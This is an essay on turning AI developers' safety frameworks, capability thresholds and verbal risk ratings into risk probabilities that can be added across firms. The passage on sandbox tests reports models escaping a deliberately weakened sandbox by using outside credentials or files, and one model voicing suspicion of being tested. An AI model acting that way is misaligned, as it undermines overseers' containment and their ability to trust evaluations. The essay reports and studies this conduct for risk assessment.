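# Converting AI Developers' Capability Thresholds and Safety Levels into Risk Probabilities That Can Be Added

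## Capability thresholds, safety levels and what adding risks requires

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a document in which the company names the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, describes how it tests for them, and commits to certain protections once a model has them. The abilities named most often are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

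A framework of this kind links capabilities to safeguards. It seldom includes a probability of catastrophe, and companies that do comment on likelihood may use words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, uses "low" and "very unlikely" in its headings. Anyone estimating the combined risk from all developers would have to convert each company's statements into a probability or an expected amount of harm, and then add the results.

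### The if-then rule

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of conditional or "if-then" commitments. Each commitment has a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must bring in a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and ASL-3 is more demanding than ASL-2.

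Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, where the weapon could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff have to find out whether a given model can do this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, they ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a task compared with a stated baseline. They also checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists these tests.

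Results like these have not settled whether the risk is high. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test is only weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the outcome was ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such a study ends. When the risk is unclear, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution. It activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

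The measures Anthropic put in place are mainly classifiers, separate models that screen what users type and what the main model answers. They also include access controls for trusted customers whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find a way around the safeguards. Security measures are meant to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run the model without protections.

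No step between the test and the classifier required anyone to estimate a probability. This limits what we can infer about risk from an active ASL-3. It indicates only that Anthropic could not rule a capability out, which is compatible with a yearly chance of a catastrophic attack of one in a hundred or one in a million.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in preparation. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and its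 *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. When a firm applies stronger safeguards, readers therefore need to know whether it has found the capability or has only failed to rule it out, because the two cases call for different probabilities.

### Capability, risk and what lies between them

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, what else they could use and what obstacles they face.

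A safety level is a named set of safeguards, or a tier of danger, that a framework attaches to a capability threshold. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, while Microsoft's "low, medium, high, critical" scale is a set of tiers. Anthropic has also changed how it uses "ASL". Until October 2024 it applied the term to models as well as safeguards, then to safeguards only, and since the rewrite of February 2026 only to protections that exist now. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future capabilities, so it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, such as a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

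A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and a size of harm. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

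Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure and a classifier blocks most requests for that help, the residual risk comes from the requests that get through, stolen weights, and anything else the safeguards miss. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's policy both include an assessment of residual risk.

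Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of probability multiplied by size of harm, usually per year. In a made-up example, a model that creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people, and a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a separate attack killing 100, has an expected harm of 10 + 1 = 11 deaths a year. Google DeepMind uses similar language in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company doesn't put a number on "severe", so the phrase resembles a risk threshold but sets no numerical limit.

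Koessler and colleagues name historical data, models and expert judgement as sources of probabilities. Estimates for the worst harms rely heavily on judgement, because there is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to count. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities, with ranges, from specialists. A facilitator might ask a dozen virologists separately for low, central and high estimates of the probability that a novice with a certain AI model would grow a certain virus within a year. The virologists then read one another's reasons and answer again, and the facilitator combines the answers.

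Developers chose capabilities mostly because they can test for them. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the options. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody yet knows how to estimate it well. Capability is easier to assess than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power. The Forum acknowledges that a threshold based on capability alone may leave out how people use a system after release. Anyone converting such a threshold into a probability has to account for that use.

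### Twelve frameworks, and some gaps

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments let them define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most of those that published a framework used capabilities.

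By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR looked for nine common elements in them. All twelve describe protections for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, nine specify when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development.

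METR also found that only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, so for these three firms the conversion into probabilities that can be added lacks its usual starting point. Only seven frameworks include an intention to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. A low test score from one of the other five firms could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

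A total based only on published frameworks would leave out other companies, in effect counting their risk as zero. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework at the time of writing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The documents also keep changing. Anthropic went through nine versions of its document between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Any number derived from a threshold therefore needs that threshold's version and date beside it.

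### Why anyone would want a total

Each company decides whether the risk from its own models is acceptable, but none of them chooses the total risk that society bears. If twenty firms each accepted a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the world would face about a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe each year.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that one developer's precautions are not enough to control the overall risk. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised to keep the risks from its own models below acceptable levels. It dropped that approach in 2026, arguing that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do by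 itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind says its own protections effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide a similar level of protection.

These statements may partly be an excuse for doing less, but they describe the risk correctly, and they make firm-by-firm judgements look inadequate by the firms' own account.

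Another reason to estimate total risk is that adding up marginal risks can understate it. Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what already exists, including other firms' models. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it may take into account what rivals have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few protections, one more probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release. But if two firms have equally dangerous models and equally poor safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk given the other's. The sum of the two marginal risks is then small, although the two models together may pose a large risk. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by requiring its Risk Reports, which it aims to publish every three to six months, to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms,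 even if its marginal contribution is limited.

Regulators may soon need to add risks too. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law requiring companies to assess their risks before training new frontier models and allowing regulators to block a model whose risk they judged unacceptable. A regulator that assessed each model alone could approve every one, even if their total risk exceeded any level it would have approved.

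### What a sum needs

Numbers from different firms are commensurable, meaning that it makes sense to add them, when they use the same unit for the same event, period and baseline. Three more conditions concern how the numbers are produced and how they combine.

1. The harm must be the same. Anthropic's policy is about the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Cohere's framework covers malware and discriminatory outputs. A probability of one plus a probability of the other is a probability of nothing in particular.

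2. The period must be the same. The aviation limit is per flight-hour and the nuclear one per plant-year. A capability threshold has no clock: a model either can help a novice make a weapon or it can't, and how often someone will try is a separate matter.

3. The baseline must be the same, meaning the situation against which one measures added risk. OpenAI compares its biological High threshold with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's comparison is with a world without generative AI.

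4. There must be a route from capability to probability. "Significantly help" has to become a number of attempts, a chance of success for each attempt with and without the model, and a size of harm when one succeeds. Koessler and colleagues call such a map of the pathways from risk factors to harm a risk model.

5. Someone must have measured what the safeguards do. ASL-3 includes classifiers, but knowing that a company has classifiers does not reveal what share of determined attackers they stop, and the residual risk depends on that share.

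6. The dependence between firms must be known. If one jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, works against four companies' models at once, their protections fail together, and treating the four as independent gives the wrong answer. Nor should an attacker who consults two models count as two attacks.

Even a sum that met all six requirements would be of little use if competent estimators could not roughly agree on its inputs. The developers give some reason to doubt that they could. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic warns that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Suppose one team puts a firm's yearly risk at one in a hundred, and a second team, with the same evidence, puts it at one in a hundred thousand. The total would then depend far more on which team made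 the estimate than on whether Mistral was included.

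## What developers and the law put on record about likelihood

OpenAI states that it estimates the probability of several kinds of severe harm, and Anthropic states that its Risk Reports quantify the risk from its models. Both companies publish tiers and ratings in words instead of these figures, and the laws that now cover them accept that form. If either company published its figures, much of the conversion to probabilities would already be done.

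### OpenAI's estimates and its tiers

OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. In it, the company reports that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still working out a method for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

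OpenAI does not go on to give any estimates. It says it estimates risks, "where appropriate and practicable", using risk tiers, which describe what a model could help someone do or could do alone. Estimating a risk here largely means placing a model in a tier. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as measurable thresholds that incorporate risk estimates, but it separates one tier from the next with words like "minimal", "meaningful" and "substantial". It calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory and expects them to change.

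OpenAI's rule for accepting risk has the same gap. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, taking into account both the scale and the probability of harm, but it does not say what level is acceptable. An outsider who sees OpenAI deploy a model therefore learns only that OpenAI considered the risk acceptable, not the size of the risk or the limit. OpenAI does record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail, which would help an auditor much more than someone adding up probabilities.

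OpenAI may have probability estimates that it has not published. It says it estimates probabilities, and it describes the document as the public summary of a fuller framework that it maintains for the European Code.

The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside the new document, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it in August 2026 and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. That figure does not measure how much risk the monitoring removes. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by mid-November.

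OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now reviews models. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Each review ends in a yes or a no. Someone could attach a probability to a safety case, but a safety case does not require one.

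### Anthropic's ratings

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it announced Risk Reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first two came out in February and August of that year. The August report has 186 pages and contains many numbers, but its conclusions about risk are ratings such as "low".

The numbers mostly measure capabilities and safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz highlights a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%, and an internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores are useful for estimating risk, but neither is a probability of harm.

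The part of the report on misalignment comes closest to a calculation. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal processing is working towards something a fully informed and reasonable person would object to. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that such processing causes and that nobody prevents. It then splits the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive (present across a broad range of inputs), and unknown and dependent on context. For each kind there are three factors, which gives

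R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. With nine numbers, anyone could compute R and compare it with another firm's.

Anthropic fills in the formula with verbal ratings. It rates expected harm as "low" for both known and context-dependent misalignment. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition, but says he doesn't know how to sum expected harm over individual computations or what to do with the result. That seems a fair criticism of the formula as a measurement tool. The formula works better as a way of organising an argument, since a critic can see which factor to dispute.

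Anthropic's claims imply that the risk is "very low", but at the end of the argument it reports "low" because its uncertainty has grown. This adjustment could be a safety margin, which should be removed before Anthropic's figure is added to those of other firms so that margins don't accumulate in the total. But greater uncertainty can also raise the expected value itself, and that increase should be included in the sum. Suppose an assessor thinks a yearly probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a thousand. The average is about one in 2,000, almost all of it from the worse case. Anthropic attributes the change to an abundance of caution, which suggests a margin, but the word "low" doesn't show how much of the change is margin and how much is a higher expected value.

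The ratings also changed over time. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned actions by the models then deployed to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It was still "low" in November for the newest model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the rating for chemical and biological weapons rose from "very low" in February to "low but not negligible" in August.

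Even these few phrases are hard to rank. "Low but not negligible" might be a higher rating than "low" or the same rating with a different emphasis. The subject of the rating has also changed. Anthropic titled the relevant chapter "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, so a reader who treats the two ratings as a trend is assuming that both chapters cover the same danger.

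A rating can also stay the same when one of its inputs changes a lot. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5, which the August rating covered, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, the November model, did so in 3.1%, less than a twelfth as often. Both models are rated "low". That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the sandbox test is one input among many. Help Net Security adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

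The biological rating rose for a different reason. Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used, and concluded that other undiscovered faults of this sort had become more likely. It had learned nothing new about what the models could do. In this respect the ratings are closer to probabilities that can be added, because, unlike the capability thresholds, they can reflect a failed safeguard.

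METR has reviewed parts of both reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the outcome by saying that METR questioned the method and affirmed that the risk was low. But because "low" has no numerical range, a reviewer who puts the risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in a million could both agree with that conclusion.

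Anthropic's three main threat models leave out cyberattacks, which thezvi thinks is odd. The omission makes it harder to add risks across firms, because cybersecurity is where OpenAI has declared its highest threshold crossed. A table of the two companies' current positions would have no Anthropic entry for cybersecurity, where the comparison is most urgent.

### Limits with numbers in them, and SaferAI's scores

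Some frameworks contain numerical limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons before release. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Both limits apply to behaviour on a set of test questions. The first can't be read as a 5% risk, because attackers can rephrase a query and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. The probability of an attack would also depend on whether the attacker had everything else needed to carry it out.

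In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025 version), Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one. This is closer to risk than a test score is, but Meta gives no probability at which a model would count as enabling a scenario. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm, also without giving a figure.

Anthropic's early policy also included a number, a sixfold safety buffer for scaling its models between evaluations, but the buffer did not measure the chance of harm. By October 2024 Anthropic had conceded that its techniques did not allow confident predictions about the buffer and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

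The widest check on what the frameworks contain is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

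One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is prepared to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. The thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies some level of risk it will accept. An outsider could in principle infer that level from the safeguards, but would need a model of the risk and a measurement of what the safeguards do, which are also missing from the forward calculation.

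In the scheme they recommend, a company would choose a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for a model's contribution to risk, such as a test score, and pair it with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reached its threshold, the safeguard indicator would have to reach its own. The company would then use a risk model to show that each pair of thresholds keeps the residual risk below the stated tolerance. Existing if-then commitments have roughly these pairs, but they lack the tolerance needed to judge whether the pairs are strict enough.

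This may not all be unwillingness. SaferAI also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. The ceiling is 75% for governance, but for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, it is 39%, the lowest of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be invented. That seems right to me, but a company can say what risk it would refuse to take without any new method.

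SaferAI's researchers scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Neither document gives a numerical tolerance, so the finding on that point probably still holds.

### What a threshold's status reveals

Without published probabilities, an estimator might use whether each model has crossed each threshold. "Crossed" means that the model's capability is at or above the threshold, and "not crossed" means that it is below. Neither shows how far the capability is from the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is weaker still, because it means only that the evidence leaves some chance that the model has reached the threshold, and that the company considers this chance too large to ignore.

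The size of that chance makes a big difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a certain capability creates a yearly risk of one in 100, and a model without it creates a yearly risk of one in 10,000. If "cannot rule out" means a 5% chance that the capability is present, the combined risk is about one in 1,700. If it means a 60% chance, the combined risk is about one in 170, or ten times higher. Disagreement about the two assumed risks would add further uncertainty.

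OpenAI treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what it could do in real use, since people keep finding better ways to draw out abilities. It also uses some tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that tests below the threshold could still have capabilities above it. OpenAI addresses this with safety margins and further evidence, including outside evaluations and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave. It then makes a holistic judgement, for which its framework includes no error rate.

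A status can also change because the company has learned more. Astra's status went from "cannot rule out" in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to "may meet" in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and then to crossed within 25 days. Anyone who had assigned a number to each status would have raised their estimate of OpenAI's contribution to world risk twice, even though much of the change was in what OpenAI knew.

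Anthropic has sometimes taken precautions even after deciding that a model had not crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case about the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers therefore cannot tell from a precaution whether a model crossed a threshold, or from the threshold decision how confident the company was.

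In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two statements Anthropic made in November 2026 about its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but warned that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its prospectus for investors, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A spreadsheet that allows only one status per company could not record both.

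thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the decision about the model. A few days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. It may also measure something other than the threshold does, since Anthropic has specified that it means a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity. But if the two quantities are comparable, "not crossed" describes a central estimate just under the line with a range that runs well past it. The factor and its range would be far more useful to an estimator than the status.

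Thezvi makes a related complaint about the threshold for novel biological weapons. In one exercise, graders judged that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Thezvi agrees, but he asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic also revised this threshold and the one for automated research between its two Risk Reports, so a status from February and a status from August may refer to different thresholds.

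### Turning the words into numbers

Other fields have had discouraging results with tables that assign a number to each word for probability. Such a table would be a shortcut here, and might set "very low" at one in 100,000 and "low" at one in 10,000.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the writing of intelligence estimates at the CIA, described an early case of people reading different odds into the same phrase. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had discussed the same evidence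 and most of them presumably thought they agreed on how likely an attack was.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its likelihood terms numerically. "Unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. In a 2009 experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por, volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and stated the probabilities they thought were meant. Their answers varied widely and were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even among people who could consult the table of definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the word helped, and Budescu and colleagues found the same benefit in a later study across 24 countries.

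Anthropic gives readers less guidance. None of the definitions that thezvi lists from the August report gives a range for "low" or "very unlikely"; they distinguish kinds of misalignment. A reader could borrow the IPCC's scale, although it was not designed for rare catastrophes. On that scale, the "very unlikely" in the second term of Anthropic's formula would put p₂ between zero and 10%. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards prevent between half and two-thirds of the harm, u₂ lies between a third and a half. The product p₂u₂ is then between zero and 5%. It still has to be multiplied by h₂, the harm if such misalignment occurs, which Anthropic does not rate in any of its headline claims.

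A range of 0 to 5% is too wide to be useful for this purpose, because nearly all the disagreement about AI catastrophe among people who call it unlikely fits inside it. Even "exceptionally unlikely", read as a yearly probability, would allow a 1 in 100 chance, which is a hundred times the level at which British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable. These IPCC terms set an upper limit but no lower limit above zero, and for rare events the estimator mostly needs to know how far below the upper limit the probability lies.

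Translating "low" into a probability also requires assuming a severity, because Anthropic applies the word to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death a year. The step from "very low" to "low" has no natural size either. Anthropic's August revision was a tenfold increase using the numbers at the start of this discussion, but a doubling using one in 1,000 and one in 500. The published ratings give no basis for choosing between these pairs of numbers.

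A risk matrix rates probability and severity separately, on a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Louis Anthony Cox examined such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He required only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one, and showed that a top cell and a bottom cell then can never share an edge. The size of a risk, its probability times its severity, grows along the shared edge, so a point just inside the bottom cell at the high end would exceed a point just inside the top cell at the low end. A matrix therefore needs middle categories to separate the top cells from the bottom ones, and those categories mix risks of very different sizes.

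Cox showed that typical matrices can compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks correctly and without ambiguity. They can also rank risks backwards. On a grid that divides probability at 10% a year and severity at 1,000 deaths, a hazard with a 9% chance of killing 900 people falls in the low band on both scales. A hazard with an 11% chance of killing ten people gets a worse rating because it is high on probability, though its expected toll is about one death a year, compared with 81 for the first. Cox found that the errors are most serious when more severe risks tend to be less likely, and that a matrix can then lead to decisions worse than random ones. Catastrophic risks from AI plausibly fit this pattern, since smaller incidents should be more common than disasters.

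Risk categories also can't be added. If five companies each rate their risk "low", the total might be low or moderate, and no rule for combining the ratings would determine which. An estimator can still use a rating as a rough constraint, because Anthropic, for example, would probably not call a risk "low" if it privately believed the chance of catastrophe was one in three. But any more precise number would be the estimator's own judgment.

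### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

Signatories to the Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and they may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate". A rating of "low" can therefore be a valid form of estimate, though the AI Office may still object to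 the reasoning behind it.

Under the Code, signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates or other suitable metrics. OpenAI's description of its cyber tiers follows this wording closely, which probably explains how OpenAI can refer to estimating probability and then present a table of capabilities. Signatories send fuller reports on each model to the AI Office and publish summaries where these are necessary under the Code.

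California's law, SB 53, puts more emphasis on publication. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it also covers models that a company uses only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by size (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), but it sets no probability that a developer must calculate or stay below. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The developer chooses how to express likelihood in each case.

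The penalties may even discourage developers from stating probabilities. A company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below one in 10,000 would give a prosecutor something definite to test, so it would expose a developer to much more legal risk than a promise to keep risk at acceptable levels. A regulator that wants figures it can add will probably have to require them from every developer in the same form.

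## The same harm, period and baseline

If two developers each published a yearly probability of catastrophe, adding the two figures could be a mistake. One developer might define catastrophe as 50 deaths and the other as 5,000. One might leave out the models it uses only internally, and the two might measure their models' risk against different baselines.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

OpenAI alone has two current definitions. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for the new laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the first definition's minimum is 40 times the second's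 in deaths and 200 times in dollars.

The higher bar has also changed. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same financial threshold, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but described the human harm only as the severe harm or death of "many individuals". "Many" could mean 100 or 10,000, so a probability estimated under the 2023 wording might not be for the same event as one estimated under the 2025 wording.

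California's SB 53 also starts at more than 50 people, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would cross California's threshold but not reach the 50-death figure in OpenAI's document, although OpenAI gives that figure as an example and not as the whole definition. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act follows California. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for putting companies' thresholds on a common scale, gives a single trigger for both laws.

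The definition of a catastrophic event in Britain's National Risk Register falls between OpenAI's two. It requires more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition of the term.

When Anthropic announced its current policy in February 2026, it described the policy as a framework for catastrophic risks but gave no number of deaths or dollars. Its first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for the new laws, so it too may be using two definitions of catastrophe that involve different amounts of harm.

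Most of these definitions can be met by either deaths or financial damage. That works for a trigger, but adding the two together requires an exchange rate. Taken at face value, SB 53 equates 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million a death, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework implies about $100 million a death. Neither the legislature nor OpenAI claims to have priced a life this way, but anyone who used these definitions to convert deaths into dollars would give each death five times as much weight under OpenAI's definition as under SB 53's. It is safer to total deaths and damage separately.

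### Expected deaths and the chance of a disaster

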